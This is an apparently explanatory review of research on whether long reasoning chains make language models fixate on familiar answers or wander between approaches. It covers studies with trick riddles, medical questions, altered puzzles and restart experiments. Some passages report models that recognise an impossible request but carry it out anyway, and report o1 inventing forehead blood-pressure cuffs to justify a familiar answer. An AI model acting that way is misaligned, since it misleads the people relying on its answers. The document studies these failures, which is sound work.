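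The lost approaches were still in the model. Making it begin with a different likely first word brought many of them back, and worked better than making its word choices more random. The first word also had a surprisingly large effect on DeepSeek's small distilled models. When Nguyen and colleagues asked one of them to add 66 and 50 in base 7, its normal chain gave 116. Starting the chain with "Okay" led to a longer, more careful chain and the right answer, 146. But when they asked another of the models for the capital of Greece, a chain that began with "The" gave Athens, and one that began with "Okay" ended with the wrong answer, Thessaloniki.

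These first-word tests show directly that a tiny change at the start can redirect a whole chain. Nguyen and colleagues say that they studied variety across repeated attempts, not recovery within one, so the tests don't show that a model can't recover once it has gone wrong. The connection to lock-in is an inference that an approach improbable at the start of a chain will probably also be improbable halfway through a failing one. If so, even a full restart would often bring back the same opening.

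## The case that longer reasoning loosens fixation

The argument for longer reasoning is that writing gives a model room to detect that its first response doesn't fit the problem. Even a model that always starts with the familiar approach may abandon it later in the chain. A model that must answer at once tends to give the most familiar answer, because that is usually the most probable one. With a longer chain, it can first write down what the question states, and everything it writes afterwards depends on those statements too.

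The odds calculation that showed how a mistake gathers support can also show how reasoning corrects one. Suppose a question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the familiar answer (walk, because it is close) starts with odds of 9 to 1. The model then writes that the car has to be at the car wash. If that sentence is 20 times as likely in a solution that ends with driving as in one that ends with walking, the odds of walking fall to 9 to 20, a probability of about 31%. A single sentence can overturn a strong habit if the model writes it and then acts on it.

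If longer reasoning loosens fixation, then on problems where the familiar response is wrong, the same model should give that response less often when it writes more before answering. Much of the evidence that seems to support this view doesn't test that prediction.

### Quick answers to trick questions

In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested language models on puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect, in which contestants sort a wall of sixteen clues into four connected groups. The walls contain red herrings, clues that seem to belong together but don't. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages. GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, solved at most 7 of 494 walls, while the show's contestants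 solved 285.

The team limited each output to 144 tokens, which leaves little room for anything but the list of groups, and left step-by-step prompting to later work. The result shows what a 2023 model produced almost immediately, so we can't infer from it what a long chain would have done.

It also doesn't show that red herrings caused most of the failures. On the original walls, GPT-4 without worked examples got 12% of the groups right, while contestants got 71%. When the researchers randomly swapped groups between walls, which breaks up most of the deliberate red herrings but keeps the same trivia, GPT-4's score rose only to 30%. In a third version, with the red herrings removed, GPT-4 solved up to 471 walls, but that version also replaced the show's trivia with simple dictionary categories.

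In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of familiarity better. They changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy comes to town on Friday and leaves on Friday three days later, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days.

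Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. The models had clearly memorised some of the riddles, because they could continue them almost word for word from the first 40% of the text. They were more accurate on riddles they had memorised better, but less accurate on the altered versions of those riddles.

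This is a mental set that comes from training. However, all nine models answered with extended reasoning switched off and gave only a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore doesn't test longer chains, though it gives a useful baseline for doing so.

### Do step counts measure mental set?

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to create a set within a prompt, as Luchins had within a single session. They used sums with a missing number, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so the solver only has to add 5 and 9. The team gave three models six problems of one type, either alone or after six problems of the other type. If the models behaved like Luchins's participants, practice on the long method would stop them from using the shortcut.

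Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in one. Each condition had only six problems, so a single problem shifts accuracy by 17 percentage points, and most of these changes amount to only a few problems.

Haq and colleagues used the number of steps in a solution to detect mental set. Correct solutions always had one step when the models answered directly and three when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, whatever problems came first. The team interprets the extra steps as a sign of mental set, but this doesn't follow, because the step count doesn't show which method the model used. A model can add 7, 5 and 9 and subtract 7 in one written line, or cancel the sevens and take three lines to explain it. To measure set, the team would need to record which sums the model did. Even then, using the long method would be weak evidence of fixation,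 as it was in Luchins's critical problems, because it gives the right answer to every shortcut problem.

### A brain bleed in a patient with no brain

Medical questions can come closer to Luchins's extinction problem, because the familiar response can be plainly wrong. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each meant to trigger a familiar response that is wrong in that case. Some put a familiar cue next to a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Others suggest a standard test or treatment but leave out information a doctor would need first. Still others give a lab result near the usual cutoff in a context where that cutoff doesn't apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information. The team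 kept only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a medical graduate.

In one question, a patient who takes an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) has become less alert. This usually suggests bleeding in the brain, and the familiar next step is a CT scan of the head. But the patient also has anencephaly, which the question treats as the complete absence of a brain, although real patients often have part of a brainstem. Without a brain, the patient can't have a brain bleed. The reduced alertness must have another explanation or may be normal for this patient, so the right answer is to obtain more clinical information.

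The missing brain rules out the familiar answer, just as the defending piece in Sheridan and Reingold's chess positions made the familiar checkmate impossible while leaving it in view. The chess experts all rejected the familiar move, but GPT-4o did not reject the familiar answer. Its response cited the patient's abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) as a possible sign of a bleed, although nobody would expect a normal EEG from a patient without a brain.

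DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the models on the 100 questions, at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. Reasoning sometimes gave the familiar reaction a false justification. In a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1's answer was to recheck the pressure, and it invented special cuffs for measuring it on the forehead. R1's chain also falsely assumed that blood pressure could be measured there.

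Newer models did much better. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same 100 questions to models available by January 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 75%, but its lead over the physicians' 66% was not statistically significant, partly because only five physicians were tested. On the anencephaly question, a stronger reasoning model worked out that a bleed was impossible and chose to ask for more information. On the blood pressure question, GPT-5.1 recognised that the reading was unreliable and based treatment on the patient's condition.

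Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. They counted a model as reliably right on a question if it was correct in at least 11 of 15 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of these questions and reliably wrong on 25%. The researchers see this as evidence that strong models can avoid mental set where people are most prone to it.

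That conclusion is too strong. Kim and colleagues report that four or more physicians were wrong on only three of the 20 questions, so on the other 17 they split three to two. Five different physicians could easily have had a majority right on many of those. DeepSeek-R1 was already reliably right on 45% of the same questions, so the newer model's advantage was just two questions. The 23-point rise in the best overall score is much better evidence of progress.

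### Better models or longer chains?

We can't tell whether longer reasoning caused the rise in scores. Shidara and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its highest effort setting, so they never compared short and long chains from the same model. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and training methods. Some may have been trained on the questions, because the team put them online.

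Kim and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base model behind V3 to write long chains, and R1 scored only two points higher than V3. The prompts asked for reasoning and both models wrote some, so this compares long chains with shorter ones. The small difference suggests that long chains alone did little for the models of early 2025, and that better training, greater scale or better use of the chain explains most of the later gain.

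Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their questions measure mental set specifically, so it is also uncertain how many of the errors come from it. The chess experiments suggest removing the misleading cue and checking whether the same model then gets the answer right. If a model still orders a head scan when the patient takes no anticoagulant, the cue did not cause the error.

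### Changing how much one model writes

The fairest test keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the amount of reasoning. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did this with 100 trick questions. One is whether to walk or drive to the rental agency across the street to return a rental car. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

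These gains support the view, but only weakly. Tang describes ten runs per question but also counts 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs, and the scores are consistent with three. In that case, each gain is nine or ten responses out of 300. The results for individual question types are noisier still, because each type has five questions and a 20-point change is three responses. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 20 points on questions that exploit default assumptions, such as that a surgeon is male, and lost 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase.

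The gains can be much larger when a model's default is to answer too quickly. Base-7 arithmetic is a good example, because long experience with base-10 sums, whether a person's or a model's, suggests the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's small distilled models usually answered such problems without checking their work. Making them begin with a word such as "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%.

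Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found a similar effect with the car wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 trials when it received only the question, but passed 85% when the prompt made it describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. Jo attributes the improvement to the model having to state the goal before reaching a conclusion, which made it explicit that the car must be at the car wash. The view predicts this result, but the test used a single question, and the prompt changed what the model wrote as well as how much.

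Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found the opposite on problems that closely resemble famous ones. They altered math contest questions and classic puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. One puzzle repeats Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits but makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning follows this condition. A reasoning model rejects it as too trivial, reinterprets the infertility as temporary, and calculates the Fibonacci sequence.

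On these puzzles, switching on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. The team also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at different lengths and had it answer immediately, on both original AIME contest questions and altered versions.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | No imposed limit |
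|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered AIME questions | 51% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Accuracy on original AIME questions | 29% | 50% | 57% | 73% |

More reasoning helped the model when the familiar kind of solution was right and hurt it when that kind of solution was wrong. The altered set has only 34 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain by about seven points, but a second set of altered mathematics questions shows the same two trends. The altered questions may need less work, which would explain why a short limit did little harm but not why longer chains did worse.

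Some of the errors may be more reasonable than they look, since a person who meets a strange condition in a well-known problem might also suspect a typo. Jang and colleagues told the model that the question contained no errors and that it should follow the conditions as written. This raised accuracy on the altered AIME questions from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, so suspecting a typo probably explains only part of the loss.

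Other 2026 evidence is harder to interpret. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. Without it, longer answers were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks. Sorting by length can exaggerate the harm, because a chain that is going badly tends to run longer. Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with five mathematical distractors, and they both sorted answers by length and set the amount of reasoning themselves. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest chains when they sorted by length, but it showed no such drop when they set the amount of reasoning.

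On questions with pieces of Python code as distractors, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate at higher reasoning effort settings, however many distractors the question contained. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate on the same questions, so the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model as well as the problem.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), raising the effort setting from low to high barely changed the length of two models' reasoning chains on arithmetic problems. The setting seems to limit how much a model writes more than it controls the actual amount. A study that finds no difference between low and high effort may therefore have compared chains of about the same length. The experiments that switch reasoning off or cut chains at a fixed point are more informative.

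### Noticing the problem and carrying on

The view assumes that a model will change its answer once it detects a misfit, but it often doesn't. On Jang and colleagues' puzzles, extended reasoning raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-32B identified the altered condition near the start from 84% to 96%. But when the model had identified the condition, it reached the right answer only 38% of the time, down from 74%. The extra writing also gave it room to argue the change away.

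*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across twelve models, using 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers added to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 avoided it in 27%, and in another 44% it recognised the problem but carried out the request anyway. The researchers chose requests that had already fooled a model, so the results overstate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The results also compare different models rather than different amounts of reasoning.

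Wu and colleagues then examined the cases in which four of the models had recognised the trap but complied. When asked about the underlying fact outside the task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This resembles what happened to the chess masters, but the masters who got stuck never saw the short mate while the familiar one was available, and these models had already pointed out the obstacle. Their compliance could come from training to be helpful rather than from fixation.

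The order in which a model writes things may also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) returned to the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework that had worked for Jo succeeded in all 100 trials when used alone, but in only 0% and 30% of 20 trials within two longer prompts like those in commercial products. Under the better of these two prompts, seven responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but five of them still failed, possibly because the model had already recommended walking before mentioning this.

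### Answers that experts had missed

People who argue that models think flexibly often cite the mathematical results of 2026 first. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a polynomial map is invertible near every point and has a constant Jacobian determinant, it has a polynomial inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to be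 found by brute force.

These results show that models can do more than repeat familiar solutions. They are weaker evidence about mental set, because experts can miss an answer for decades without being fixated. The answer may just be hard to find, and a model may succeed because it knows more techniques or tries more of them.

The Erdős and Jacobian results also don't show how often a single chain escapes a bad start. If each independent attempt has a chance $p$ of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts finds it is $1 - (1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time, even though 999 chains in every thousand fail. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations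 of fluid flow. Those agents may have shared their work, so the formula is only a rough guide. To judge single chains, we would need to know how many attempts at the Erdős and Jacobian problems failed, and whether each successful chain began with a wrong approach and then abandoned it.

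## The case that models wander rather than fixate

A chain can also fail by abandoning the right approach, as R1 did in the round-table problem. According to a third view of long chains, models typically fail this way, either leaving promising approaches too early or reaching a right answer and then continuing to reconsider it. This is the opposite of the chess masters' fixation.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) give this view a simple mathematical form in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*. In their model, the possible solutions form a tree that splits in two at every decision, with one correct endpoint at depth $d$. If the solver explores the branch it needs with probability $q$ at each decision, it finds the solution with probability $q^{d-1}$. With $q = 0.95$, that probability is 63% at depth 10 and 8% at depth 50. Such a solver looks competent on easy problems and fails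 on hard ones without fixating on any idea.

### Good ideas dropped early

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising line of reasoning before developing it. They studied R1 and another early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They used a separate language model to divide each chain into "thoughts" by finding expressions such as "alternatively" and judging whether each one marked a real change of approach. On AIME 2024, wrong answers had on average 225% more tokens than right ones (about 3.3 times as many) and 418% more switches (about 5.2 times as many). Wrong chains therefore switched roughly 1.6 times as often per token, so their length alone doesn't explain the extra switches.

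A model that doesn't understand a problem will also try one thing after another, however. To separate this from underthinking, Wang and colleagues had two distilled versions of R1 judge whether each thought could lead to the right answer. They counted a thought as correct if either judge was fully confident. Their underthinking score is the average share of a wrong answer that comes after its first correct thought. If a wrong answer has $L$ tokens and its first correct thought ends at token $C$, its own score is

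$$\frac{L - C}{L}$$

and the team averages these scores over all the wrong answers. An answer with no correct thought scores zero. In one QwQ chain, the first thought was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gives a score of about 0.95. On AIME 2024, QwQ averaged 65.0% and R1 37.0%. On the hardest problems of another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, R1 was more accurate than QwQ but had the higher underthinking score.

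More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. Errors by the judges could account for much of this figure, which weakens it as evidence for wandering. In the team's test, the judges labelled 18% of wrong thoughts as correct. If a chain contains six thoughts, all wrong, and the judges err independently at that rate, they will label at least one as correct with probability $1 - 0.82^6$, or about 70%. Many chains had more than six thoughts, and the QwQ chain above had 25. The judges also saw the right answer, which could make a vague opening look more promising than it was.

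### Discouraging the switch

If premature switching causes wrong answers, making models switch less should raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. They subtracted 3 from each word's raw score, which the software converts into a probability, and this cut the word's odds by a factor of about 20.

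This penalty raised QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%, but R1's only from 73.8% to 74.8%. R1 used fewer than half as many switch words under the penalty (5.7 per answer instead of 13.8). Since its accuracy rose by only one point, most of its switches probably weren't causing wrong answers.

Penalizing switch words also discourages switches away from bad ideas. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent only switches away from promising ones. When a switch word appears, a separate model scores the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, inserts a sentence calling the idea promising, and lets the reasoning model continue from there. It does this at most three times per problem. The accuracy of DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under Wang's penalty.

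But these gains depend on a suspiciously exact threshold. At 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the small model scored only 30.0%. For the larger QwQ-32B, a threshold of 0.70 raised accuracy from 79.5% to 86.7%, while 0.69 and 0.71 both lowered it to 73.3%. Real underthinking would be unlikely to respond only at exactly 0.70. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 runs, yet every AIME score for SmartSwitch matches a whole number of questions out of 30, as it would in a single run, where the difference between 30% and 40% is three questions.

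Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SteadyThought* by having models finish the thoughts they had abandoned. They blocked words such as "wait" and "but" so that the model had to continue in one direction, and kept the continuations that led to a right answer. They then trained the model to prefer these continuations to its original text. For comparison, they retested Wang's penalty and the harsher method of *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), which almost bans reflection words throughout the chain.

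| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Unchanged model | Penalty on switch words | Reflection words blocked | SteadyThought training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

These are averages over eight runs of 30 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. Blocking reflection words lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points in three of the four models, which suggests that on hard problems those words often introduce something useful. The selective training helped all four. When the researchers trained two of the models only to imitate the successful continuations, without comparing them with the abandoned versions, accuracy fell at least slightly. The gain from selective training therefore doesn't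 come just from training on more correct solutions, and these models do seem to have been abandoning lines of reasoning they could have finished.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the training made models stick to bad ideas. They collected first thoughts that another model had judged wrong, and had the models continue from them. The 1.5B model reached the right answer 13.2% of the time before training and 20.3% after, and Qwen3-8B went from 23.5% to 26.6%. So the training made the models steadier without making them more likely to stick to a wrong start. But most continuations from a wrong start still failed after training, which we would also expect if early errors locked models in. We can't tell how many of those failures the wrong start caused without comparing them with fresh attempts at the same questions.

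### A first guess that keeps returning

Models can also wander after they have found the right answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, trace much of this behaviour to a guess that the model never writes down. To reveal the guess, they made models skip the reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", R1 guesses two. When it reasons, it correctly counts three but then keeps rechecking the count.

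Chains were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the guesses were furthest from the model's final answer than on the other half. This held across three models and tasks that included letter counting, logic and AIME problems. The models took about equally long to reach a first answer whether the gap was large or small. The extra text came mostly after that first answer, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the added length.

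Dang and colleagues then ran two causal tests on DeepSeek's 14B distilled model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the chain reached its first answer. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. It may have become shorter simply because a model can't check its answer against a question it no longer has. But the deletion also reduced the difference in length between high-conflict and low-conflict questions, from 43% to 13% on AIME 2024, as we'd expect if the question kept bringing back the guess.

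The other test changed the guess itself. For each of several hundred letter-counting questions, the team trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave the count, and trained control versions on statements about other words. Teaching a wrong count where the model's guesses had been good lengthened the average chain from 355.5 tokens to 454.9 and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Teaching the right count where its guesses had been bad shortened the chain from 600.8 tokens to 412.1 and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that the guess affects the rechecking, although it comes from one simple task and one model.

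The finding fits neither view completely. These chains appear to wander, but the cause is a first idea that keeps interfering with later reasoning, as the smothered mate did for the chess masters. The masters stayed with their first idea, whereas the models usually reject theirs, and the interference mainly makes them use extra tokens. The models' first idea also comes from training and the question, not from the prefix, so a restart would probably bring it back.

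### When one "wait" leads to another

In the worst cases, a model repeats the same text until it runs out of tokens. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reflection words such as "wait" help cause these loops. In 6,023 responses from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as right ones. The team also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and another "wait" became about 100 times more likely over the next 20 tokens. Reflection can therefore reinforce itself, much as a mistake does in the earlier odds calculation. However, a tiny probability may still be small after a hundredfold increase.

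When Ding's team penalised reflection words, the share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off answers dropped from 86% to 37%, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same. If the loops had been the main reason those answers were wrong, preventing them should have produced many more right answers. Either most of the looping chains would have failed anyway, or the penalty caused about as many wrong answers as it prevented.

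A model may instead loop because it can't find a way forward. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tend to loop less, and that small models trained on a larger model's chains loop a lot even when the larger one rarely does. It also showed, in an artificial task, that a model gets stuck when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and an easy circular step is available. On this explanation, a model often writes "wait" because it is stuck.

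The use of "wait" can also depend on where it appears in the chain. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer as chains grew and found that it often jumps at some point. Before the jump, models tend to use "wait" to extend or reconsider their reasoning, and afterwards mostly to introduce a recheck. Blocking the word everywhere removes both uses, which may be why it lowered accuracy on AIME.

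### New methods, same premise

People who believe in lock-in can reply that a model may change its method and keep the mistake. Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, and the question asks for its average speed. Here is an invented chain:

> The average of 60 and 40 is 50 km/h. Alternatively, try an example. One hour at each speed covers 100 km in 2 hours, which is 50 km/h. Let me use algebra instead. If each leg takes t hours, the distance is 60t + 40t = 100t, and 100t ÷ 2t = 50. Wait, let me check with a graph. The line is at 60 for half the time and at 40 for the other half, so its average height is 50. All the methods agree on 50 km/h.

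The chain changes method three times, but every method assumes that the car spends equal time at each speed. The two legs are equal in distance, so the slower one takes longer. If the town is 120 km away, the car covers 240 km in 2 + 3 = 5 hours, an average of 48 km/h. Someone counting switch words would conclude that the model jumps between short thoughts, but the error comes from keeping its first assumption throughout. Because the methods agree, the wrong answer also looks better supported than it is.

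Real chains can behave like this. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, describe "flaw repetition" on factual questions, where a model's attempts look different but follow the same flawed idea. It was less of a problem in models trained with both example chains and reinforcement learning than in models trained with only one of these. In one chain that Lu and colleagues examined, QwQ-32B had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It kept writing that it would try a different combination, but it alternated between the same two attempts about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

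Evidence from counting kinds of steps is also inconclusive. *TRACES* (2026) found that wrong chains on mathematics problems contained both a greater variety of steps and more loops than right ones, so the same chains offer support for both wandering and fixation. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that wrong chains on logic puzzles were shorter, more repetitive and quicker to settle on an answer, which looks like early commitment. But it compared wrong chains from one model with right chains from another, so the differences may come from the models.

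### Tracking assumptions instead of switch words

To separate the two views, researchers would need to record which assumptions each step relies on and check, at every change of method, whether the old assumptions could still have led to the right answer. If the model dropped assumptions that could have worked, it was wandering. If it dropped false ones, the switch was justified. If it carried a false assumption into the new method, it was fixated, even if it often wrote "alternatively".

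*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. In its system, a language model translates each step of a reasoning chain into a fixed notation, and a program adds it to a tree of results and assumptions. The program can then check whether a correct solution is still reachable from each branch. The team applied the system to logic grids, planning problems and the Game of 24, mostly with chains from Qwen3-8B.

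Of the steps flagged as underthinking by their switch words, half left a branch that could no longer succeed. A penalty on those words would therefore suppress good switches about as often as bad ones. When the model abandoned a branch that could still succeed, it typically spent about a fifth of the chain elsewhere. But these chains were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length on the same task (odds ratio 1.07), because the model usually found another way. Drawing a conclusion that the earlier results didn't allow was much more harmful (odds ratio 2.9), and the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these mistakes.

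So on these puzzles, abandoning a good line mostly wasted tokens, while wrong answers came more from uncorrected mistakes. An important exception was that between a sixth and a third of the failed chains, depending on the task, had already contained a complete, correct solution. After leaving it, most of these chains gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

The evidence on abandoned branches is less reliable than the rest. Human experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking, compared with 78% of the unsupported conclusions. Li and colleagues count eleven failure types, but none is a false assumption that survives a change of method, so they haven't yet measured what would decide between the two views. They could probably use their trees to measure it for puzzles like these. For mathematical proofs and open-ended work, researchers would first need a way to tell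 whether an abandoned line could still have succeeded.

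## Whether the early error causes the failure

Wrong answers often follow wrong first steps, but hard problems make both more likely. Difficulty alone can create a large gap in accuracy between chains that start well and those that start badly.

### How difficulty can imitate lock-in

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, half of them easy and half hard. It solves 90% of the easy ones and makes a wrong first step on 10% of them. It solves 10% of the hard ones and makes a wrong first step on 90% of them. Suppose also that the first step doesn't affect whether the model solves the problem, so within each group it succeeds as often after a wrong first step as after a right one.

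| | Solved after a right first step | Solved after a wrong first step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 405 of 450 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All problems | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

A wrong first step doesn't lower the score on either easy or hard problems. Scores in the bottom row are still 64 points lower after a wrong first step, because most right first steps come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems.

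More generally, let $s_i$ be the chance of a right first step on problem $i$, and $a_i$ the chance of solving it. If the first step has no effect on any problem, the apparent gap is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, a)}{\bar{s}\,(1 - \bar{s})}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the $s_i$. In the example the covariance is 0.16 and $\bar{s}$ is 0.5, which gives 0.64. Any set of problems on which good starts and good results go together will show some gap.

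Comparing chains that one model writes for the same problem controls for difficulty. If chains with one opening succeed more often than chains with another, the difference must come from the text of the opening. Difficulty can't explain all of the gap that Liao and colleagues found, since it was 43 points even among questions whose solution rates differed by at most 33 points. But openings can differ in more than their mistakes, such as in how much of the solution they complete.

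Comparing chains on the same problem is less informative about cause when the measured feature, such as length, describes the whole chain. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 chains per question with each of ten models. For a given question, shorter chains were more often right in most of the models, and chains with a smaller share of steps in abandoned branches were more often right in all ten. However, a model that is failing to solve a problem may try and abandon more approaches, so the failure could be causing the abandoned branches.

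Feng and colleagues then took 64 chains per problem and selected the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points on AIME 2025. This isn't causal evidence, as they present it, because accuracy would also rise if abandoned steps were only a symptom of failure. Selecting people without a fever similarly finds healthier people, even though fever doesn't cause the illnesses it accompanies. To learn how the text of a chain affects the answer, researchers have to change the text.

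### Labelling the traps

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment we need. The team collected 6,000 chains from four models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models got wrong. They split each chain into segments at paragraph breaks and used another language model, GLM-4.7, to look for the point where the chain went wrong.

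They locate a trap at the earliest segment with a wrong commitment, meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips don't count. The judge also marked later segments in which the model questioned the mistake, checked it or tried another approach. To measure how hard a trap is to leave, the team cut the chain after the trap, at these attempted repairs where possible, and sampled $N = 36$ continuations. The escape probability is the share that reach the right answer:

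$$p_{\text{escape}} = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{N}$$

In a sample of 484 failed chains, 89% contained a trap. The share fell from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest.

The 89% figure is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. The judge was given the right answer and instructed to identify "exactly one trap", although it could also report that there was none. A competent reader who has a failed chain and the correct answer will usually find a wrong assumption somewhere. Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them, which suggests that the mistakes were real but doesn't show that they caused the failures.

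We would also need to know how often successful chains contain traps. Chen and colleagues don't report this, but we can calculate a lower bound from the counts for their training data. They removed 406 chains as inconsistent because the judge had marked them as never escaping a trap, even though they ended with the right answer. At least 143 of the remaining chains with traps must also have succeeded, because several groups of problems had more trapped chains than wrong answers. Only 771 successful chains had no trap, so the judge found a trap in at least 549 of 1,320 successful chains, or 42%.

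Traps were therefore more common in failures, but a chain with a trap was far from certain to fail. Traps were also more common on harder problems, rising from 53% of chains on problems that three of the four models solved to 100% on problems that none solved. The 100% was inevitable because the team had also removed every wrong chain without a trap.

### Cutting the traps out

Restarts provide the more useful evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where each trap was. They then compared restarts from three cuts in the chain: just before the predicted trap, at a later attempted repair (which leaves the trap in the prefix), and at a random point.

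| Share of restarts reaching the right answer | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later attempted repair | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8B model | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20B model | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

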